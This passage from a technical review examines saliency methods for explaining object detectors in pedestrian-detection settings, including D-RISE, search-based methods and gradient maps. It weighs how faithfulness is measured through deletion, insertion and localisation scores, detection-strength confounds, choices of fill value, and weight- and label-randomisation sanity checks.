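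More fundamentally, the map can't show a change in what the detector relies on. When a pedestrian steps from plain asphalt onto a crossing, the detector may start to use the stripes, but IncX keeps moving the old map along with the person. Calderón-Peña and colleagues assume a rigid object that doesn't rotate and argue that this works well enough in driving. That assumption fits a car ahead in the same lane better than a walking person, whose legs move and who may turn around. An engineer could reduce the risk by computing a new map every second or whenever the score jumps.

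### Searching for the most important regions

Random masks spend many runs on uninformative combinations. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, instead divide the image into about 100 irregular patches of similar colour and search for the best order in which to reveal them. For a set of patches $S$ out of all patches $V$, the search uses the score

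$$F(S) = g(S) + 1 - g(V \setminus S)$$

$g$ is the highest product of IoU and class score among all candidate boxes when only the given patches are visible. The first term rewards patches that are enough for the detection, and the rest rewards patches whose removal destroys it. The search starts with an empty set, tries every patch, keeps the one that gives the highest $F$, and repeats with the remaining patches.

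The second part helps when the detector needs several regions together. Suppose $g$ is 0.8 when both the pedestrian's head and legs are visible, and 0 when either is missing. Showing only the head gives 0, and removing only the head also gives 0, so the head's $F$ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Removing an irrelevant patch of road leaves $g$ at 0.8, so its $F$ is 0 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The search therefore picks the head or the legs first.

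The brightness of the map is less reliable than the order of the patches. The method gives the first patch a fixed value and each later patch the previous value minus the size of its own gain in $F$. If three patches add 0.6, 0.5 and 0.02 to $F$, their values are 0, −0.5 and −0.52, which become 1, 0.04 and 0 after rescaling. The second patch looks almost irrelevant, although it added nearly as much as the first.

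With 100 patches, the search makes 100 trials in the first round, 99 in the second, and so on, for a total of 5,050. Each trial needs two runs, one with the chosen patches and one with all the others, so the full search takes 10,100 runs. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by working in phases. Each phase tries all the remaining patches once, keeps the best, discards those with very small gains, and postpones those with middling gains. It then retests only a short list of promising patches until the gains drop off.

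The table gives their results for correct detections on COCO by Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words. Higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | Detector runs | What the runs explain | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 5,000 | All detections in the image | 0.441 |
| Visual Precision Search, 50 patches | 2,549 | One detection | 0.520 |
| PhaseWin, 50 patches | 537 | One detection | 0.479 |
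| Visual Precision Search, 100 patches | 10,100 | One detection | 0.546 |
| PhaseWin, 100 patches | 2,853 | One detection | 0.514 |

D-RISE can reuse the same runs for every detection, whereas the searches must start again for each one. For ten pedestrians at a crossing, PhaseWin with 50 patches needs about 5,400 runs, slightly more than D-RISE. The search therefore works well for an accident investigator asking about one person but poorly for explaining whole scenes.

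PhaseWin reports in its abstract that it keeps over 95% of the original search's faithfulness using about 20% of the runs. But in the paper's table, with 50 patches it keeps 92% of the insertion score using 21% of the runs, and with 100 patches it keeps 94% using 28%. The reduction also depends on the detector. With Florence-2, which outputs its boxes as text, PhaseWin still needed 2,184 runs, compared with 2,548 for the full search.

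ODAM scored 0.310 in the same comparison, but this probably makes gradient maps look weaker than they are for an ordinary driving detector. Chen and colleagues argue that gradients locate evidence poorly in models that mix text with image features, and a detector with a fixed list of classes doesn't mix the two. The searches also choose patches by nearly the same quantity that the insertion test records, so part of their lead comes from that overlap.

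Chen and colleagues justified the search with a classical guarantee for scores with diminishing returns, where a patch adds less the more patches are already visible. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the earlier work, shows that $F$ can't have this property except in the trivial case where patches don't interact. A patch adds exactly as much to $F$ when it comes first as when it comes last, so if its gain can never rise in between, it must stay constant. The search may still work well in practice, but the old guarantee doesn't apply. The new paper offers guarantees under different assumptions about how evidence accumulates.

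### Explaining objects the detector missed

The most dangerous error at the crossing is leaving a pedestrian out of the list of detections. D-RISE can explain this case because its target doesn't have to come from the detector. The engineer draws a box around the missed person and labels it "pedestrian", and D-RISE measures how closely the candidates match that target under each mask. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a missed backpack whose straps the map marks. They suggest that the detector recognised useful features here and the failure happened later, for example in NMS.

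They also say that gradient methods can't explain a missed object, because the backward pass has no starting point. This is true of the final list of detections, but the engineer can start from the raw score of a discarded candidate, as described earlier. A box around the missed pedestrian might have a raw score of −2, which the sigmoid turns into a confidence of 0.12. To pass a threshold of 0.3, the box would have needed a raw score about 1.15 higher.

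D-RISE depends on the same discarded boxes. If the detector produces no candidate near the missed person under any mask, all the weights are close to zero and the map shows nothing useful. Inspecting the candidates is also a better way to check the explanation for the backpack, because they show directly whether NMS removed a good box.

A miss by a two-stage detector is harder to explain when the first stage proposes no region around the person, because the second stage then has no score to differentiate. The engineer can feed the labelled box into the second stage, but the resulting map explains what would have happened with a proposal there. To explain the actual miss, the engineer should start from the first stage's score for the best-fitting reference box.

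Unlike a gradient map, masking works without access to the network's internals. It can use a different candidate for each mask, while a gradient map explains only the one the engineer chose. It can also reveal that something in the scene prevented the detection. If hiding a parked car makes the pedestrian's box reappear, D-RISE gives the car a lower total than empty road.

Gu and colleagues tested this on COCO objects that Grounding DINO had missed. They revealed each image gradually, in the order given by a saliency map, and counted how often the detector found the object at some point. It found 44.4% of the objects with PhaseWin, 41.3% with Visual Precision Search (both with 100 patches), 26.9% with D-RISE, 16.4% with Grad-CAM and 13.8% with ODAM. Grad-CAM and ODAM, the two gradient methods, can therefore produce maps for missed objects, but their maps were much less useful here. A poor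 choice of candidate box could account for some of the gap.

In each of these successes, the detector missed the object in the full image but found it when only part of the image was visible. For a missed pedestrian, the patches still hidden when the detector found the pedestrian would be the first place to look for the cause. However, the detector had many chances to succeed, because finding the object in any one of many partly revealed images counted as a success. Even Grad-CAM's order, which doesn't distinguish between objects of the same class, worked for one object in six. Before concluding that a parked car caused the miss, the investigator should cover only the car in the original frame and check whether the detector then finds the pedestrian.

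## Measuring whether a saliency map is faithful to the detector

Researchers cannot directly observe which pixels a detector relied on, so they evaluate saliency maps with indirect measures. Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in the order the map ranks them and record the detector's response. Localisation scores compare the map with the object's labelled box without running the detector. Many papers report both kinds of measure in one table, and a method can outperform others on one kind but not the other.

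### Removing and restoring pixels

The deletion test removes the most salient pixels first, so the response should collapse early if the map has marked the evidence. For a classifier, the response is simply the class score. For a detector it has to follow one particular object while boxes shift, shrink and disappear. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, adapted the test to detectors, and Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, uses this response:

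$$f(x) = \max_{(b,c,s)\in D(x),\; c=c_0} \mathrm{IoU}(b,b_0)\cdot s$$

$D(x)$ is the detector's output for image $x$, a list of boxes $b$ with classes $c$ and confidences $s$. The detection being explained has box $b_0$ and class $c_0$. If no box of that class remains, $f$ is 0.

As with D-RISE, the response comes from the best-matching box, which may belong to a neighbour. If the pedestrian's own box disappears and a neighbour's box has an IoU of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.9, the response is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 rather than 0. In a crowd, the curve can therefore level off well above zero even when the map is perfect.

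The area under the curve of $f$ against the share of pixels removed summarises the test in one number, and lower is better. If $f$ falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0, the area is 0.08 when $f$ reaches 0 after a fifth of the pixels are removed, and 0.4 when it reaches 0 only after all of them are.

The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most salient pixels first, so a higher area is better. It tests whether the marked pixels are enough for the detection, while deletion tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can score maps differently when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the head covers 10% of an image, the legs 10% and the road 80%, and the response is 0.8 as long as either the head or the legs are visible. The first map ranks the regions head, legs, road, and the second ranks them head, road, legs. If each region is added or removed in one step, both maps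 get an insertion area of 0.72, because the head alone is enough. Their deletion areas are 0.16 and 0.8, because the second map ranks the legs last and they stay visible until the end.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels. Squaring every value in a map makes the weaker regions much fainter on the overlay but doesn't change the order, so the area each test measures stays the same. If an engineer concludes from the colours that the stripes mattered a tenth as much as the body, neither test has checked that conclusion.

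Small objects also make it hard to tell a good map from a mediocre one. A pedestrian 85 pixels tall and 35 wide covers about 0.3% of a 1,280 by 720 frame. If the response reaches zero after 0.3% of the pixels with a perfect map and after 0.6% with a mediocre one, both areas under the curve are below 0.003 and look the same in a table. Cropping the image around the pedestrian spreads the part of the curve where the maps differ over more of the test, but it also removes distant context, so the test can no longer show whether the detector used it.

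### Scores that compare the map with the box

The pointing game finds the map's brightest pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the object's labelled box. The score is the share of hits. The energy version adds up the saliency inside the box and divides it by the saliency in the whole image:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

Some researchers use the object's exact outline instead of its box, which is stricter because a box around a person includes background between the legs and beside the head.

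Both scores measure plausibility, because they are higher for maps that look the way a person expects and neither formula includes the detector's response. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that such scores assume the model uses only the object and not its context. If 60% of the detector's score for a pedestrian came from the body and 40% from the crossing stripes, a faithful map would have an energy score of 0.6, while a map that wrongly left out the stripes would score 1.

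A map that ignores the network can score higher than a saliency method that uses it. Zhao and Chan scored only detections whose IoU with the labelled box was above 0.9. For those detections, a single dot at the centre of the predicted box would always hit the labelled box, and a uniform map over the predicted box would put more than 90% of its saliency inside the labelled box. On COCO, ODAM, the best of the methods they compared that don't retrain the detector, scored 91.9% for hits and 73.1% for the share of saliency inside the box.

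Some methods get part of this advantage from the way they build the map. G-CAME multiplies its map by a Gaussian centred near the object. In a two-stage detector, region-of-interest pooling cuts off a gradient map computed at the feature pyramid at the edge of the proposal. Such maps score well on localisation whether or not the detector used the object's surroundings.

The same objection applies to visual explanation accuracy, which Zhao and Chan list among their faithfulness results. This metric computes the IoU between the object's outline and the part of the map above a threshold, and repeats this for many thresholds. ODAM scored 0.163, D-RISE 0.157 and Grad-CAM 0.039, but the scoring again removed no pixels and did not use the detector.

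User studies at least make it clear that they measure human judgment. Zhao and Chan showed 40 users the maps of four methods for 120 correctly detected objects and asked which gave the most reasonable insight into the detection. Users ranked ODAM first in 53.8% of trials and D-RISE first in 35.1%. Petsiuk and colleagues showed users D-RISE maps from an accurate detector and a weaker one, for objects that both had found. The accurate detector's map was preferred in 50.2% of responses, and the weaker detector's in 27.4%. That result is encouraging only if better detectors rely on more sensible evidence, and a detector can be accurate while relying on a shortcut.

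Localisation scores can still reveal problems. If the map's brightest point is across the street from the pedestrian in half of all cases, either the detector is relying on something strange or the saliency method is failing, and both are worth investigating. But a high score doesn't show that the map is faithful to the detector.

### What the published comparisons found

The table lists three comparisons on COCO photographs. The numbers are comparable only within a study, because each study used a different detector and scale.

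| Study and detector | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Energy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues, YOLOv3 | Pixel gradient | 0.046 | 0.456 | 73.0% | – |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.405 | 52.3% | – |
| | D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.562 | 96.6% | – |
| Zhao and Chan, FCOS | Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| | D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6% | 17.4% |
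| | ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9% | 73.1% |
| Gu and colleagues, Grounding DINO | Grad-CAM | 0.153 | 0.244 | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| | D-RISE | 0.040 | 0.441 | 95.0% | 18.5% |
| | ODAM | 0.052 | 0.310 | 54.3% | 20.3% |

Of the methods in the table, Grad-CAM does worst on deletion and insertion in all three studies, as expected, since it can't tell one person from another. Two variants not in the table did even worse on some scores: Grad-CAM++ on insertion in Zhao and Chan's test, and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ on both deletion and insertion in Gu and colleagues' COCO test. The ranking of the better methods is less certain. ODAM beat D-RISE on every measure in Zhao and Chan's own test, but D-RISE beat ODAM on everything except the energy score in the 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues. D-RISE also came out ahead on their two other datasets, with insertion scores of 0.618 against 0.478 on RefCOCO,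 where the model finds an object from a description, and 0.281 against 0.201 on rare objects from LVIS. Xiang and colleagues, who tested Deformable DETR on street scenes, also found that D-RISE beat ODAM on both deletion and insertion.

Differences between the detectors may explain much of this. FCOS is convolutional, so the gradient of a detection's score reaches only a small window around one cell of the feature pyramid. Grounding DINO and Deformable DETR use attention, which lets the gradient spread much further. That would account for the fall in ODAM's energy score from 73.1% to 20.3%, since part of the high score on FCOS would come from the detector's architecture. If so, results from one family of detectors are a poor guide to another, and a manufacturer would need to test the methods on its own network.

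How far one method beats another also depends heavily on the measure. On FCOS, ODAM's energy score is four times that of D-RISE, but their deletion scores differ by less than 1%. Judged by the localisation scores alone, ODAM would seem far more faithful. On YOLOv3, plain pixel gradients almost match D-RISE on deletion but fall well behind it on the pointing game.

Petsiuk and colleagues' test somewhat favored D-RISE, because they scored all the methods with the same similarity measure that D-RISE uses to build its maps. The gradient maps explained only a class probability, so they can't be expected to identify the pixels that the box's position depends on.

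Gu and colleagues score the class and the box separately. On COCO, D-RISE and ODAM have practically equal deletion areas for the class score, at 0.089 each. For the box's IoU, D-RISE has the lower area, 0.364 against 0.398, so its advantage on the combined deletion test seems to come from the box's position. On insertion, D-RISE keeps a clear lead for the class as well, with 0.508 against ODAM's 0.366. An engineer investigating why the detector called a road sign a pedestrian needs the class scores, and one investigating a misplaced lower edge needs the box scores.

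Researchers in the field complain about the lack of agreement on how to run these tests. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe research on evaluating explanations of detectors as limited and fragmented, with many studies borrowing tests made for classifiers. Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2026), in *ODExAI*, note that there are no established standards and propose a framework that scores each method on localisation, faithfulness and complexity. Scoring the three separately is sensible, but the overall faithfulness score, the insertion area minus the deletion area, is more doubtful because both areas depend on how strongly the detector initially responded.

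### How detection strength distorts the scores

The detection strength $f_0$ is the response before the test removes any pixel. Take two pedestrians, one close and well lit with $f_0 = 0.9$, the other half hidden with $f_0 = 0.3$. Suppose their maps are equally good, in that the response falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the last pixel goes. The area under a straight line is half its starting height, so the deletion areas are

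$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9 = 0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.3 = 0.15$$

A lower score counts as more faithful, so the half-hidden pedestrian's map looks three times better, even though the only difference is the detector's initial confidence.

Insertion has the opposite bias. If the response rises in a straight line to its final value, the areas are again 0.45 and 0.15, but a higher area is now better, so the strong detection gets the better score. The bias remains when deletion is subtracted from insertion. If a map's insertion area is $0.7f_0$ and its deletion area is $0.2f_0$, the difference is $0.5f_0$, which is still larger for the strong detection.

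Comparing two methods on the same detections avoids most of this problem, since $f_0$ is the same for both. High-confidence detections still dominate the average, because halving the deletion area lowers it by 0.225 for the near pedestrian and by 0.075 for the hidden one. The problem is more serious when comparing groups of detections, such as day and night or near and far. Safety engineers want to make these comparisons, and a pedestrian is most likely to be missed when confidence is low.

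One correction is to divide the curve by $f_0$, which gives 0.5 for both pedestrians above. Zhao and Chan report the score in percent, and one of the measures in Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad's review divides by the original confidence. However, division exaggerates small changes in weak detections. If $f_0$ is 0.02 and removing a distracting patch of background raises the response to 0.06, the curve rises to 300% of its starting value, although the response has changed by only 0.04.

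Counting pixels doesn't avoid the confound either. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a minimum-subset score, the smallest number of salient pixels whose removal changes the prediction. Suppose a detection counts as lost once the response is below 0.25. On the straight lines above, the strong detection is lost after 72% of the pixels are removed and the weak one after 17%, only because the weak one started closer to the threshold.

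### An audit on two pedestrian datasets

Florez-Zela measured how large the effect is on driving images, using one fixed detector, a YOLOv8s trained on COCO, and two datasets filmed from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. Florez-Zela took one frame in ten from each pedestrian's track, discarded pedestrians less than 30 pixels tall, and drew 6,000 pedestrians from each dataset. The detector kept boxes with confidences as low as 0.001, because a normal threshold would have removed the weak detections the audit was about. It found 4,386 of the pedestrians in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD with an IoU of at least 0.5. Florez-Zela divided each dataset's detections into thirds by confidence before computing any maps, then chose 100 from each third, for a total of 300 pedestrians per dataset.

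The main method under test was D-RISE, with 2,000 masks and five repetitions for each pedestrian. Both the maps and the deletion test used a crop about three times the width and height of the person's box, so the person filled roughly a ninth of it. The deletion test removed pixels in 25 steps by setting them to zero.

The last column below is an added calculation, the mean deletion area divided by the mean detection strength.

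| Dataset | Confidence | Deletion area | Mean $f_0$ | Area divided by $f_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.125 | 0.577 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.039 | 0.229 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | Middle | 0.063 | 0.434 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.161 | 0.742 | 0.22 |

Most of the increase in deletion area with detector confidence reflects stronger detections rather than less faithful maps. In JAAD, the area grows fourfold from the low-confidence third to the high-confidence third, but only by about a quarter after division by $f_0$. In PIE, the area divided by $f_0$ grows by about a tenth.

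The rank correlation between deletion area and $f_0$ was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 over all 600 pedestrians. Within the low-confidence thirds it was still 0.73 and 0.80, while the confidence from the full frame had almost no correlation with deletion area. The detector responds differently to a crop than to the whole image, so an engineer has to record $f_0$ on the same crop that the test uses. Sorting pedestrians by the confidence in the detection list isn't enough.

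To compare the datasets fairly, Florez-Zela grouped pedestrians with similar $f_0$ into five bins. In the three bins between 0.2 and 0.8, deletion areas were higher in PIE than in JAAD by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048, all statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the bin with the largest gap, a randomly chosen PIE pedestrian would have a higher area than a randomly chosen JAAD pedestrian about 70% of the time, leaving ties aside. The lowest and highest bins showed no clear difference, but some of them held only about 30 pedestrians from one dataset.

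The same detector and method gave maps that scored worse on one dataset than on the other, even at equal detection strength. Florez-Zela concludes that explanation quality needs checking separately for each operating domain. That is good advice, but the maps may not be the cause of the gap, because some detections take more pixel removal to eliminate than others. Suppose two pedestrians both have $f_0 = 0.7$ and perfect maps, and the test removes up to half the crop. The response reaches zero after 20% of the pixels are removed for a pedestrian in plain view, and after 10% for one who is partly hidden. The areas are then 0.14 and 0.07. If PIE contains more people in plain view, its areas would be higher even with equally faithful maps. Florez-Zela names occlusion, size and lighting as possible remaining confounds, but the groups were too small to separate them.

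The engineer could also run the deletion test on the same detection with the pixels in random order and in an order from a slow search, such as Visual Precision Search, and report where the map's area under the deletion curve falls between the two. This comparison would help because a detection that is hard to destroy raises all three areas.

The paper gives two values for the maximum share of the crop that the test removed, 0.5 in the text and 0.3 in the table of parameters. The area is divided by this maximum, so it affects the absolute values. For example, if the response falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0 as a pedestrian filling a ninth of the crop is removed, the area is 0.10 with a maximum of 0.5 and 0.17 with a maximum of 0.3. The comparison between PIE and JAAD should hold either way, provided both used the same value, but anyone repeating the audit needs to know which it was.

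Florez-Zela also tested EigenCAM, which keeps the strongest common pattern in one layer's activations and uses neither a class nor a gradient. Its mean deletion area was 0.350, against 0.112 for D-RISE, so by this test it was much less faithful. Its correlation with $f_0$ was 0.74 overall and as high as 0.92 in one low-confidence third. The gap between the datasets was positive in three of the five bins, but none was significant after correction.

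Neither method is gradient-based, so the audit provides no figure for ODAM or Grad-CAM. The confound should affect them too, because it comes from the arithmetic of the area and not from the way a method builds its map. The strength of the correlation for these methods is still unknown, but it would be easy to measure, since gradient maps take far less computation than the D-RISE maps the audit already produced.

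### Blanked pixels and unfamiliar images

The deletion test has another weakness that matching on $f_0$ can't fix. After a few steps, the detector's input is a street scene full of holes, which resembles nothing in its training data. The response may fall because the evidence is gone or because the holes themselves disrupt the detector, and the curve looks the same in both cases. Scattered holes may well be more disruptive than one compact hole of the same total size, since they break up edges and textures across a wide area. This might be part of the reason noisy pixel gradients did so well on deletion with YOLOv3.

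Blanking pixels can also leave evidence of the object behind. If a perfect map marks exactly the pedestrian's pixels and the test turns them black, a black silhouette of a person remains on the grey asphalt. A detector might well still report a pedestrian there, which would give the perfect map a poor score. Black fill also hardly changes dark clothing at night, the same weakness as a black baseline in Integrated Gradients. Florez-Zela handles the sensitivity to masking by interpreting only differences between datasets. That works if the artefact is equally strong in both, but black fill changes a bright frame more than a dark one, so lighting could contribute to the difference between datasets.

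Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the fill matters, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They computed maps with seven methods for 116 test scans and removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: far darker than anything in the scans, far brighter, or equal to the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and excluded the patch from the transformer's attention, so it took no part in the computation. The table gives the deletion areas for three of the methods and for a random order.

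| Order of removal | Far darker | Darkest value in scan | Far brighter | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the very dark fill, every method scored almost the same as a random deletion order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse, because the fill lowered the confidence wherever it was applied. With attention masking, the gap between random and the best methods grew from 0.009 to 0.176. A deletion score can therefore be uninformative without a random baseline, and none of the three detector comparisons in the earlier table gives one in its main results.

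Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but their results support this less well. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, were the top two methods under all four fills. Their order changed, but their confidence intervals overlapped each time. These results suggest that the fill affects how well the test separates good maps from bad ones more than it affects which maps rank highest.

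The random baseline applies directly to detectors. The warning about black needs care, because the study's dark fill lay well outside the range of the scans, whereas black is an ordinary value in a photograph. Black fill in a driving image is closer to the column for the darkest value, where the test did separate the methods from random. Attention masking carries over only partly. It suits detectors whose transformer works on image patches from the start. DETR runs a convolutional backbone first, so excluding a pedestrian's locations from its attention would still leave traces of the pedestrian in neighbouring features. A purely convolutional detector such as YOLOv8 has no comparable way to exclude locations.

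Poolpol and colleagues also warn that methods told which class to explain have an advantage over methods that aren't, and that a fair comparison has to remove it. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, most of the way to the random baseline. In Florez-Zela's audit, D-RISE was told which pedestrian to explain and EigenCAM wasn't. The gap between their scores (0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM) is a good reason to prefer D-RISE for explaining one pedestrian, but it reflects both the methods' quality and the information they were given.

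HiResCAM's cell-by-cell product may not be more faithful than Grad-CAM in every network. On an MRI classifier, under attention masking, Grad-CAM did better on both deletion and insertion, with insertion scores of 0.637 against 0.583. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their unsmoothed product did worse than Grad-CAM on COCO. The MRI classifier was right for only 57% of scans, predicted no boxes and falls outside the class of networks for which HiResCAM has a guarantee. The MRI result therefore can't be applied directly to detectors, but it is a reason to test both formulas on the network in question.

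One remedy for unfamiliar images is to retrain the model on them. In a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, which Poolpol and colleagues summarise, researchers remove the most salient pixels from the images and retrain the model on what is left. Because the model has now been trained on images with missing pixels, any remaining loss of accuracy should come from the lost information. Several saliency methods did about as well as a random choice of pixels.

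Retraining can make a faithful map look wrong, though, because the new detector may rely on different features from the original. Suppose a detector uses crossing stripes to find pedestrians, and a faithful map marks the stripes. If researchers remove them from every training image, the new detector may learn to use people's bodies instead and perform just as well. The stripes would then seem unimportant, although the original detector depended on them. Comparing five methods at four levels of removal also takes 20 training runs, which is a lot for a detector, and the results don't show whether the map for a single accident is faithful.

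The remedy that takes less computation is to fill the holes with something that fits, such as a blend of the surrounding pixels or the output of an image-repair model. ROAD, a test that Poolpol and colleagues mention, uses this approach. Replacing the stripes with asphalt produces a scene that could have appeared in the detector's training data, so a drop in the pedestrian's score is easier to interpret. However, the fill can introduce new evidence. A repair model filling the area above a pair of shoes may well paint in a person, and blending tends to leave a blurred patch in the shape of whatever was removed.

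Every fill has some bias, so it makes sense to repeat the test with two or three fills and include a random order each time. If a gradient map beats the random order by a wide margin on the same pedestrians with black, blurred and repaired patches, the choice of fill is unlikely to be the reason. A margin that appears with only one fill probably reflects the detector's reaction to that fill.

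## Testing whether the map depends on what the detector has learned

The pedestrian and the stripes at the crossing both have strong edges, so a program that only traces edges would mark both. Its output might look like a saliency map, although it would be the same for any object detector. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods produce maps very similar to an edge detector's, and they proposed two tests to identify such methods. Each test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

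### Scrambling the weights or the labels

The weight test replaces trained weights with random ones and computes the map again for the same image. The cascading version randomises the output layer first, then each earlier layer in turn, until no trained weights remain. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

The label test involves training a second network on the same images with the labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. In a road dataset, shuffling would break any link between stripes and the label "pedestrian". If the second network's map for the crossing looked the same as the original, the bright stripes on the original would be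 no evidence of a learned shortcut.

The tests used an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet, along with small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps barely changed even when every weight was random.

Integrated Gradients can pass or fail the randomisation test depending on whether the maps are compared with their signs. Suppose four pixels have brightnesses of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average gradient is 1 for each. With a black baseline, their contributions equal their brightnesses. If random weights change the gradients to −1, 1, −1 and 1, the contributions become −0.9, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1. The rank correlation between the two maps is −0.4 with the signs, but 1 without them, because the maps are then identical. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern on Inception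 v3, where a bird's outline stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost at once.

A method can pass these tests without being faithful. Grad-CAM passed them, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that it can highlight a strip of the image that has no effect on the output.

### Three detectors and four saliency methods

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, by the team behind the DExT toolkit, extends both tests to detectors. For the weight test, the researchers took Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, and randomised 25%, 50%, 75% and all of their weights, starting from the last layers. They explained the detections with Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

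They compared the maps using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are, and by eye on six criteria. For each combination of detector and method, they scored what they saw in the majority of 15 randomly chosen detections, giving 1 point for a good result and −1 for a bad one.

| What the map from the randomised detector should do | Combinations that lost the point |
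|---|---|
| Not look like an edge map | SSD with all four methods |
| Not highlight only the object being explained | None |
| Highlight more than one object | Faster R-CNN with both versions of Guided Backpropagation |
| Differ in texture from the original map | Faster R-CNN with both versions of Guided Backpropagation |
| Show no artefacts, such as a checkerboard | Faster R-CNN with all four methods |
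| Differ in its range of values before rescaling | None |

A combination that earned at least one of these points got a bonus point, so the maximum was 7. With every method, EfficientDet scored 7 and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 1 with both versions of Guided Backpropagation and 5 with both versions of Integrated Gradients.

The paper is inconsistent about which combinations passed. According to its results section, all the methods pass because every map changed in some respect. The scoring guide also treats a single good result as a pass, so a combination could fail five criteria, score −3 points and still pass. But several captions state that Faster R-CNN fails, and the table shows clear differences between the detectors. A pass under the lenient standard shows only that the map was not completely independent of the weights.

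The last criterion makes passing especially easy. Multiplying the final layer's weights by 1,000 would multiply every gradient by 1,000 and change the range of values, but the rescaled map would look the same. Every combination earned this point and the bonus that came with it.

### Checkerboards and the similarity score

A checkerboard pattern in the map can come from the layout of the network's layers. If a layer's filters are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row falls under two filter positions and the others under one. In two dimensions, a pixel can fall under one, two or four positions. The backward pass adds up the signals from all these positions, so some pixels systematically receive more than their neighbours. In Faster R-CNN, the uneven sampling in region-of-interest pooling can have a similar effect. Randomizing the weights doesn't remove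 the pattern, because it leaves the layout unchanged.

The pattern can inflate SSIM, which compares small patches of two maps, $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\,m_A m_B}{m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{2\,c_{AB}}{v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance and $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches. The full formula also adds small constants to prevent division by zero.

Suppose a patch of four cells has values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 in the trained detector's map and 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 in the randomised detector's map. The covariance is 0, so SSIM is 0. Adding the same pattern (+0.3, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3) to both patches changes them to 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3. The covariance rises to 0.09, each variance is 0.10, and SSIM is 0.9, although the parts that came from the image are still uncorrelated.

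Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the high similarity of Faster R-CNN's Guided Backpropagation maps to this effect. When they randomised the weights, the centre of the grid pattern moved, but the SSIM score stayed high because the pattern itself was similar. The maps therefore depended on the weights more than the score indicates. The maps would still be a poor guide for the engineer, since a bright square on a stripe could be part of the grid.

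### Shuffled labels on sonar images

Training a detector on COCO takes a long time, so the researchers ran the label test on a smaller dataset of sonar images of marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons. They trained one SSD detector on the correct labels. They trained a second on labels with random classes and random noise added to the box coordinates, until its mean average precision on the training images reached 80%.

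None of the four methods failed the test. For some objects, such as a chain, the two detectors' maps highlighted clearly different features, but for others they differed only in intensity and texture. The researchers therefore recommend testing each class separately. In a vehicle, a good result for cars wouldn't be enough to trust the maps for pedestrians.

The two detectors' maps differed greatly in intensity. In the three examples shown for smoothed Integrated Gradients, their largest values differed by a factor of more than ten trillion, a difference that rescaling hides completely.

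For road scenes, the result supports only the claim that these methods respond to the training labels in at least one SSD detector. Sonar images have no crossings or parked cars, so the test can't show how the maps treat context that regularly appears next to an object.

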